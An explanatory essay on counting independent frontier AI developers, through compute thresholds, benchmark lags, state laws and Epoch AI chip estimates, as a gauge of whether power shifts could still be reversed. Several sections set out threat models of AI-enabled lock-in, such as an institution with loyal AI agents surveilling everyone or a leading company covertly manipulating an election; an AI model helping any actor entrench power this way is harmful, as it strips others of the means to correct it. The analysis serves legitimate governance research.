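# Counting independent frontier AI developers as a sign of whether decisions can still be reversed

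## Why count the developers at the frontier of AI?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the companies replace them with stronger ones every few months. Some researchers worry about what would happen if one of these companies, or a government that controlled it, pulled far ahead of the others. While several organisations have AI of similar strength, if one misuses its systems, the others have comparable means to oppose it. If one had a long enough lead, there might be nobody able to oppose it, and outsiders could find it very hard to reverse a bad decision by its leaders.

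The number of organisations at the frontier of AI is therefore an obvious indicator to watch. People measure an indicator because they think it changes along with something they cannot measure directly, as a doctor takes a temperature to learn about an infection. In this case, the thing they cannot measure directly is whether the world could still undo what a leading AI company did.

A frontier developer is an organisation able to build AI models at or near the best level that exists at the time. That level rises, so an organisation can drop out if its models stop improving. Legislators have needed a fixed threshold instead. California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, covers developers that have trained a frontier model or begun to train one (Mayer Brown, 2025). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 floating-point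 operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps on a chip. The lawmakers were concerned with harm to the public, and the bill text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), adds that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too. People count rivals to find out which organisations could stand up to the strongest one, and a company well over the legal threshold may still be too far behind to do that.

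Compute is the computing capacity of AI chips, which developers use to train, test and run models. Analysts measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP). They add up different kinds of chip in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100.

A training cluster, also called an AI supercomputer, is a set of AI chips linked closely enough to train one model. An organisation without access to one of the largest clusters will struggle to train a frontier model, so it matters who owns them.

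An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers set during training, are public. But *Extreme Power Concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that running AI at scale still depends on Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, the equipment maker ASML and the big cloud companies.

A capability index combines a model's results on many standard tests (benchmarks) into a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Analysts can use such an index to work out a follower's lag, the number of months it takes to reach a score the leader already had.

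### What makes a shift of power reversible

Reversibility is the degree to which others can still resist, correct or undo a decision or a shift of power. The Nazi government meant its Reich to last a thousand years, but it lasted twelve because states outside its control had the armies to defeat it. By contrast, when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies brought down the Aztec empire, which had stood for about a century, nobody who wanted it back had the strength to restore it. It did not return even when Mexico became independent of Spain three hundred years later.

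Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses both cases as examples of states that fell to outside force. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, and the paper defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as an AI system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given human. It calls a feature of the world locked in at some moment if the feature's long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. The paper rejects a simpler definition from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, on which lock-in means that key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. That definition doesn't specify who has to be able to make the change, and a dictator, for example, can always change his own policy.

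Reversibility depends on whether a decision can be reversed by others, not only by the people in power. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill treats as central the cases in which the people in power could change society but never will. Reversibility in such a society is close to zero, because no one else can change it. MacAskill also notes that the definition of lock-in doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable", so no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker kinds of dependence on the past. Reversibility, too, comes in degrees, and a count of developers can at best suggest whether it is rising or falling.

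AI could remove some of the causes that have kept any regime in history from being permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favoured new values, and rebellion from within as causes that have ended past governments. AI systems do not age, and copies in many places would survive an accident or an assassination. Loyal AI soldiers and officials would not join a coup. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse similarly argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that leaders with automated militaries and bureaucracies can rely on a much smaller coalition of supporters. Of these causes, foreign intervention most clearly requires that another power exist.

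*AGI and Lock-in* considers how an institution could protect itself if it had uncontested military and economic dominance, the ability to produce any number of reliably loyal AI agents, and a settled wish to keep its power. Such an institution could assign an AI system to watch each person if it had to. It could use fewer resources by concentrating on preventing a few things: weapons of mass destruction in other hands, escape into uninhabited parts of space, and the growth of a competitor of similar economic or military strength. The paper concludes that nobody on Earth would overthrow it. It claims only that this is feasible and leaves open how likely it is, and it is less confident that AI systems would hold their values steady over long periods than it is about the rest. The argument assumes uncontested dominance, and a world with several comparable AI developers, each able to act without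 the others' permission, has probably not reached that point. This is the best reason for counting them.

An institution could lock in its power in stages, without having all of this in place at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can secure their rule for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, and infers that the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. If he is right, anyone who waits for signs of permanence will be too late.

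### From a count to a check

Several developers at a similar level do nothing by existing. For them to keep a leader's actions reversible, a chain of conditions has to hold:

1. Several developers are at a similar level.
2. At least one rival can notice what the leader is doing.
3. That rival can match it in time.
4. That rival is willing to resist.

Suppose the head of a leading company uses an unreleased model to manipulate a national election. Other companies have models nearly as good, but they may not notice, because the model has never been on sale and the campaign is covert. If they do notice, they need to counter it before the vote, and a four-month lag is short if the vote is a year away but long if it is next week. With a large enough lead, the leading company would have what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate all others if it chose to. A rival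 that could respond might also choose not to, because it sells to the same government, depends on the same supplier, or supports the candidate.

A count is evidence only about whether developers are at a similar level. The three later conditions in the chain need other evidence. If an observer is certain that several developers are at a similar level, and each later condition has an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the whole chain has about a 51% chance of holding (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

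The willingness to resist is the most doubtful assumption, because a lasting settlement does not require a single winner. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for an institution that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up by agreement. MacAskill describes treaties between two countries that both build their police and military AI to enforce the terms indefinitely. He also considers a world where defence is so much easier than attack that each power keeps what it has. Each could then entrench its own regime at home, and its rivals, though still strong, could not interfere. An observer would count several strong actors in all of these worlds.

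A low count is also only weak evidence that decisions can no longer be reversed. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways that AI could end in catastrophe, concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment; one must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Those means include courts, elections, regulators and a company's own staff, which a count of developers leaves out. They may weaken over time, however. *Extreme Power Concentration* includes an argument that power has stayed open to challenge largely because rulers needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse and officials who could delay, and that AI removes this need. If so, automation shifts power even in a world with several leading AI developers, and a count would miss that shift. The count would also matter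 more, because outside rivals would have to provide more of the check on each developer as its internal checks weakened.

Researchers who have asked whether advanced AI should come from one project or several mostly lean towards several, without much confidence. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* offers a best guess that centralising the work is probably bad on balance, because of the risk of concentrated power, but calls the matter very unclear. *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that multiple projects could remove quite a lot of the worry about one dominant project. For either position to hold, there must be several companies and they must be able to check one another.

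### Measuring concentration

A simple count gives large and small developers the same weight. Economists have better tools, built to study competition between firms, that work on anything that divides into shares, such as the world's AI compute. Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the developers' shares, from largest to smallest, as fractions that add up to 1.

The concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few holders:

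CRₖ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

CR1 is thus the leader's share and CR4 the share of the top four together. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes in every holder and gives the large ones extra weight by squaring:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI equals 1 when a single holder has everything and 1/n when n holders have equal shares. It is also the probability that two chips picked at random from a very large stock have the same owner. Competition authorities, who use the index to judge mergers, often enter shares as percentages, which makes the maximum 10,000.

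The effective number turns the index back into a count:

Effective number = 1 / HHI

The effective number of holders is the number of equal-sized holders that would give the same concentration. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament, allowing for their size.

If four developers each have a quarter of the compute, the HHI is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and the effective number of developers is 4. If one developer grows to 70% while the other three shrink to 10% each, the HHI rises to 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52 and the effective number falls to 1.9. The measure has a weakness, because two developers with 60% and 40% also have an HHI of 0.52 and an effective number of 1.9.

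| Shares | Headcount | CR1 | CR4 | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 4 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 60%, 40% | 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.9 |

When the leader's share goes from 25% to 70%, the headcount and CR4 stay the same, while CR1, the HHI and the effective number all change. But the HHI is exactly 0.52 both for the developer with three small rivals and for the pair at 60% and 40%. In the pair, the follower has two thirds of the leader's compute and might plausibly keep up. Among the four, the nearest follower has a seventh. An effective number of 1.9 could be read as almost two comparable developers, but in the second row of the table one developer is far ahead of the rest. The ratio between the top two shares, read alongside the index, helps in judging whether a rival could match the leader.

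These formulas need shares, so they can't be applied to how many months each developer lags behind the leader. Counting developers by lag requires a cut-off, such as being within six months of the best model, and a different cut-off can give a different number.

### What a good indicator must do

An indicator of reversibility has to change before one developer becomes dominant, because afterwards the people who would have acted on the warning may have lost the means to do so. MacAskill's example of rulers who turn ten secure years into twenty shows why this is difficult, since the period that matters could be short and look unremarkable at the time. Developers' shares of chips under construction ought to give earlier warning than the scores of models already on sale.

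The indicator should also rarely reassure people when rivals can no longer intervene. A false alarm, raised while rivals still can, wastes money and political effort and damages some credibility, but people can correct it later. If the indicator wrongly reassures people about an irreversible shift, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards, so it is sensible to accept a fair number of false alarms to avoid it. The headcount of four in the table above does badly by this standard, as would any count that listed two developers separately when one supplier could switch off both.

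Finally, a useful sign must be one that people outside the companies can measure. A developer planning to act unchecked would have strong reason to conceal how far ahead it was, so a figure based on its own reports is least reliable when it is most needed. Outsiders can collect evidence of large chip purchases, new data centres and public model releases. They can find much less evidence about a company's strongest unreleased model, and almost none about whether its rivals are willing to oppose it until those rivals have to act.

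## Who counts as a frontier developer?

The number of frontier developers depends on how close to the best model a developer has to be, and nobody has settled that. Lawmakers and researchers draw the line by the compute that went into a model, its test scores, whether the developer has ever had the best model, or a legal definition. On data from 2025 and 2026, these rules give between two and twelve frontier developers.

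### A fixed amount of training compute

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Under the bill text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the original training run.

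A fixed compute threshold is practical for regulators. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that compute is easier to measure than other inputs to AI and tends to rise with a model's capabilities. A company can also work out before training whether the law will apply.

A fixed compute threshold is a poor way to count rivals. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, from twelve developers. Seven were American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now called SpaceXAI), three were Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai), and the others were France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Aramco and OpenAI both count under this threshold, but few people would expect Aramco, whose model took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, to be able to rival OpenAI.

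The Chinese developer DeepSeek was missing from the list. Its R1 model of January 2025 scored 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the same as SpaceXAI's Grok 3 at 139.1. Grok 3 had the largest training run on the list, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If R1 was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek reached a similar score with less than a fortieth of the compute.

Outsiders also often have to guess how much compute a developer used. When a company had published too little, Epoch AI estimated the compute from the model's benchmark scores. On models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 0.79 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below 10^25 but could not rule out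 that they were above it.

At California's threshold of 10^26 operations, the same list shrinks to Grok 3 and, on an estimate that Epoch AI calls speculative, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and had no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a count at that threshold, using the best public estimates, would have left out OpenAI and Google, which had the highest-scoring models in the world at the time.

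The number of models above any fixed training-compute threshold also keeps growing. Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that developers would divide their training compute between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. When they tested the method on 2020 to 2023, the actual counts all fell within its 90% ranges. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first three columns of figures are running totals at the end of each year, and the last covers only that year's new models.

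| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | New models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts count models rather than developers, and one company can release several models a year. Epoch AI names forecasting the number of developers as a priority for later work.

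The total could keep growing while the number of frontier developers shrinks. In Epoch AI's most pessimistic scenario, investment levels off and only one or two developers keep paying for the largest training runs, but the number of models above 10^26 FLOP still reaches 61 by 2030. This happens because old models stay in the total and smaller developers keep passing a threshold that the leaders passed years before.

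### A share of the largest training run

A threshold can instead move with the frontier. In the last column of the table, a model counts if its training took at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In June 2025 that meant a tenth of the compute used to train Grok 3, or 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimates, five developers had a model that large: SpaceXAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Google qualified only through a model from 2023, and Meta only through one still in training. If the threshold were about a third of the largest run, only SpaceXAI and Anthropic would qualify, Anthropic only barely.

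Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 new models a year under this rule. This is weak evidence that the top group will keep its size, because the steadiness follows from their assumptions. For every year from 2025 to 2028, they drew the largest run's share of all training compute from the same range, 5% to 50%, and divided the rest among smaller models in the same way. The actual count varied more, with 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

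The share of training compute used by the largest run limits how many developers can be at the top. Kumar and Manning explain that if one run uses half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, while a run that uses 5% leaves room for twenty. They expected more companies to join, so they gave more weight to the smaller shares.

### A score near the best

A rule based on test scores measures the results a developer got rather than the compute it used, so it lets in developers that used their compute efficiently. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores runs to 13 August 2026, before that autumn's releases. Anthropic led with 162.5, and OpenAI's best model had 161.7. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, had 157.3, followed by Google with 157.1, Alibaba with 156.4, SpaceXAI with 156.2, and DeepSeek and Meta with 155.2 each. Mistral's newest model had 142.5.

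The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month, so a distance in points can stand in for a distance in time. A developer one month behind would be 1.2 points below the leader, and a developer six months behind would be 7 points below. (Measuring each follower's actual delay takes more care.) Counted this way, the number of frontier developers in August 2026 was:

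- 2 with a cut-off of one, two, three or four months (Anthropic and OpenAI)
- 4 with a cut-off of five months (adding Moonshot and Google)
- 6 with a cut-off of six months (adding Alibaba and SpaceXAI)
- 8 with a cut-off of seven months (adding DeepSeek and Meta).

The count triples as the cutoff moves from one month to six, and the whole increase comes after the fourth month. DeepSeek and Meta scored about 0.3 points below the six-month cutoff, but Epoch AI's 90% ranges for their scores extend roughly two points either way. The data therefore aren't precise enough to distinguish a count of six from a count of eight.

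The count also depends on the date. In mid-August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI was the only developer within one month of the best score, and five developers were within six months. New releases can change the count overnight. If Anthropic had released a model five points better in August 2026, the six-month line would have risen to about 160.5, and every developer except Anthropic and OpenAI would have fallen below it. Google would have been no weaker than the day before, but it would have been further behind the best, and that distance is what matters in a contest with the leader.

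A different test can put different developers at the frontier. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found four companies within 25 points of each other in March 2026: Anthropic (1,503), SpaceXAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). Under the usual chess formula, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons, so voters rated the four nearly equal. SpaceXAI ranked second on Arena, but its best model that month was 6.5 points behind OpenAI's on the ECI, a gap of between five and six months at the recent pace.

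The ECI is the better guide because it combines many tests, while Arena measures which answers people like. Stanford HAI's report also cites research suggesting that developers can improve their Arena rating by adapting to the site. The report's list of leading companies includes Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424 but omits ByteDance and Z.ai, although the report elsewhere gives ratings of 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview and 1,454 for Z.ai's GLM-5.

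### Having held the record

Since March 2023, only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have held the highest ECI score. Counting record-holders is simple, hard to dispute, and doesn't require a cut-off in points.

However, counting only companies that have held the record can leave out a developer that is almost level with the leader, and a company can be strong enough to resist the leader without ever having led. Anthropic lost the record in September 2024 and did not regain it until June 2026, so a count of companies that had held it in the past year would have excluded Anthropic in early 2026. Yet its Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scored 155.0, and the record until that day was 155.1. SpaceXAI has never held the record, though its Grok 4 came within 0.6 points in July 2025.

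### Lists made by law or agreement

New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same compute test as California's SB 53. All three states also define a large frontier developer as one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers have most of the duties, including, in Illinois, a yearly independent audit from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

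New York adopted the revenue test late. Its original law covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law excludes companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It does cover foreign developers, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws reach practically every major frontier developer in the world, because they apply wherever people in those states can use the model.

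The revenue test is a sensible way to decide who can afford paperwork and audits, but a poor way to identify rivals. It counts affiliates' revenue, so a conglomerate like Alibaba passes easily whatever the quality of its models, while a start-up with a better model might not. Chinese developers are the most likely to be left out. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

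New York will soon have an official list of large AI developers. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register before 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). From that date, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the state office to publish the names of the large developers that have filed. Privately held companies must also tell the office who owns 5% or more of them, which could help show whether two developers have the same owner. The list will be incomplete if some companies don't file, and the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

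California's legislators seem to have expected their threshold to go out of date. The law, as reproduced in AGORA, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that they keep applying to developers at the frontier. The department must also aim for definitions that people outside the companies can verify.

Voluntary lists are less useful for counting frontier developers. Signing the White House accord of September 2026, for example, did not require a strong model, and a strong developer could have stayed out.

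### The rules compared

This table applies the rules to the figures above. The compute estimates are more than a year older than the ECI scores, so some of the differences come from that gap. "Best score" means the highest ECI score on 13 August 2026.

| Rule | Date of data | Who passes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | June 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai, Mistral, Aramco | 12 |
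| More than 10^26 FLOP (the compute test in the three state laws) | June 2025 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic (speculative) | 2 |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | June 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | 5 |
| Within one month of the best score | August 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Within six months of the best score | August 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, SpaceXAI | 6 |
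| Has held the ECI record since March 2023 | August 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Within 25 Arena points of the best | March 2026 | Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Google, OpenAI | 4 |
| New York's published list | From January 2027 | No names yet; OpenAI and Anthropic have to register | – |

Anthropic is the only company that passes every rule that has a count. OpenAI fails only the 10^26 test, almost certainly because the estimates are old and incomplete. Google and SpaceXAI pass most of the rules but were more than four months behind in August 2026. Meta passes on compute but narrowly misses on scores.

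Alibaba and Moonshot qualify only under the six-month rule, and DeepSeek only if that cut-off is extended by a month. Mistral qualifies only under the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Xiaomi is missing because Epoch AI's scores and compute list don't include any of its models, so its absence is not evidence of how good they are. Every rule that admits a developer from outside the United States has either a low compute threshold or a generous allowance on scores.

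### Which rule fits the question

Someone who wants to know who could resist a leader should count developers by how far their scores trail the best. A rival needs systems of comparable strength soon enough to matter, and no other rule measures both strength and timing. The cut-off should depend on how quickly the harm could happen. If a leader could do something irreversible within a few weeks, only Anthropic and OpenAI were close enough in August 2026 for one to match the other in time. If it would take half a year, six developers, or perhaps eight, were close enough. Because the count varies this much, it is better to report it at several cut-offs.

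This rule has weaknesses too, such as leaving out unreleased models. Google's place in August came from a model in its lighter, cheaper Flash series, and the company may have had a stronger model internally.

A general score can also hide a weakness in the skill that a contest would depend on. If the leader used AI to attack computer networks, its rivals would need models that are good at defending them. In October 2026 Epoch AI compared models on cyber tasks alone and found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A strict six-month cut-off on cyber skill would probably leave out every open-weight developer that Epoch AI tested.

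Finally, scores don't show how many copies of a model its developer can run. Moonshot was third on the index in August 2026, slightly ahead of Google. If Moonshot had only a small fraction of Google's chips, it could put far fewer AI systems to work against a leader, even with an equally good model.

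## How much of the world's AI compute does each developer control?

Test scores don't show how many copies of a model its developer can run, so judging which developers could rival a leader also requires measuring their compute. No company publishes a full inventory of its chips. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, which tracks how many AI chips exist, who owns them, and how much compute the largest developers use.

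### How Epoch AI estimates compute

The estimates start with chip sales. Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips and reports its revenue from them every quarter, but it seldom says how many it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing each quarter's revenue among the chip generations on sale, using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and then dividing each generation's share by an average price pieced together from press reports and analysts. It put the 2024 price of the H100 and its upgrade, the H200, between $25,000 and $32,000 per chip.

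Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, called Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate, about 15% below Huang's figure, is the more serious error because each Blackwell chip has roughly two and a half times the compute of an H100.

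Estimates for other chips are weaker. Google designs its own chips, TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI has to estimate both what Google pays and what each TPU costs. In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about which TPU generations Google had been buying, and its figure for total TPU compute rose by 36%. Two months later Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had deployed, and Epoch AI cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90% ranges run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

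The next step is to work out who bought the chips. The largest customers are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which run very large data centres. Nvidia said that these five accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. To split that half among them, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and checks them against each company's reported capital spending. Analysts' figures for 2024 gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Using the same share for 2025 would imply that Meta spent a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips than in 2024, despite an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13%.

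Large buyers also get discounts, which means that they receive more chips than their share of revenue suggests. If hyperscalers account for a fraction h of sales and pay a fraction d less than other customers, the correction is

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With half the market and a 10% discount, this comes to 0.95 / 0.90, so Epoch AI credits them with about 6% more chips.

Estimates of who owns AI chips can assign chips to the wrong owner, miss them or count them twice. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both "Oracle" and "Other", inflating the world total by about 5%. Smuggling is harder to correct for. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips were smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its central estimate for official purchases since 2022 is 400,000.

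Epoch AI adds up different chips by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that developers now widely use. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion such operations a second and a Trainium2 about 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as 0.66 H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3.

These are theoretical speeds, and chips also differ in memory and in how fast they move data. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training models and less accurate for inference, which means running a finished model. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. A developer with the newest chips may therefore be able to run a larger share of the world's AI workers than its share of H100-equivalents.

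Finally, some chips have been sold but aren't running yet, because they are in a server factory or waiting for electricity. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running between six weeks and six months after the sale. Because the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, the length of this delay greatly affects how much compute is running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them would have been running if the delay was three months, and 12 million if it was six.

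### Who owns the chips

The five hyperscalers held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

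A list of chip owners is a poor guide to who builds frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2026, own almost none of the chips they use. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own many chips and rent large numbers of them to other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta have leading AI labs, but much of their compute goes to advertising, video recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. SpaceXAI is the exception among the large developers, because its parent company, SpaceX, owns most of the chips SpaceXAI uses.

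The rise from 63% to 71% still matters because it means fewer companies decide who gets compute. But it gives little information about whether the developers themselves are becoming more equal or less.

### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the compute that five American developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column of the table divides each estimate by the 16 million H100-equivalents that would have been running worldwide, assuming a three-month delay before chips start running.

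| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% | 4% |

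Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the different kinds of evidence behind the five figures. OpenAI's figure is among the firmest because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's overall sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

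The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small. Spending data also raise some doubt about the figure, because 1.4 gigawatts is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% as large as OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests this may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or pays less for its chips.

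The Google figure involves more guesswork. Epoch AI starts from the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes about 69% of them were running, and attributes 46% of those to Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. Google has said that around half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, which averages to 46%, but thinks anything from a third to two thirds is plausible. The Meta figure depends on a similar guess about how much compute its recommendation systems use.

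SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because Epoch AI could add up the chips at SpaceXAI's two big sites near Memphis. Even so, Epoch AI gives two figures, 635,000 in its documentation and 615,000 in its launch announcement.

### How concentrated is the compute?

The HHI for the five developers uses their shares of the 6.13 million H100-equivalents they had between them:

HHI = 0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100² ≈ 0.22

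The effective number of developers is 1 / 0.222, or about 4.5, and it stays at 4.5 if SpaceXAI's figure is 635,000. OpenAI had 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI.

The next table repeats the calculation at the ends of the 90% ranges.

| Case | Leader and its share | Leader's compute ÷ second's | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | OpenAI, 28% | 1.1 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
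| All five at the low end | OpenAI, 29% | 1.2 | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| All five at the high end | Google DeepMind, 29% | 1.2 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind high, the others low | Google DeepMind, 44% | 2.0 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI high, the others low | OpenAI, 42% | 2.2 | 0.27 | 3.8 |
| SpaceXAI high, the others low | OpenAI, 28% | 1.2 | 0.21 | 4.7 |

If all the estimates are too high or too low together, the result hardly changes, because the shares depend only on how the developers compare with one another. In the worst case, Google DeepMind had far more compute than Epoch AI estimates and every other developer had far less. This is very unlikely, because it would take five large errors at once, all increasing Google DeepMind's share. Even then, Google DeepMind would have had about twice as much compute as the next developer, and the effective number of developers would have been 3.6. On this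 evidence, no developer was close to dominating the others in compute at the end of 2025.

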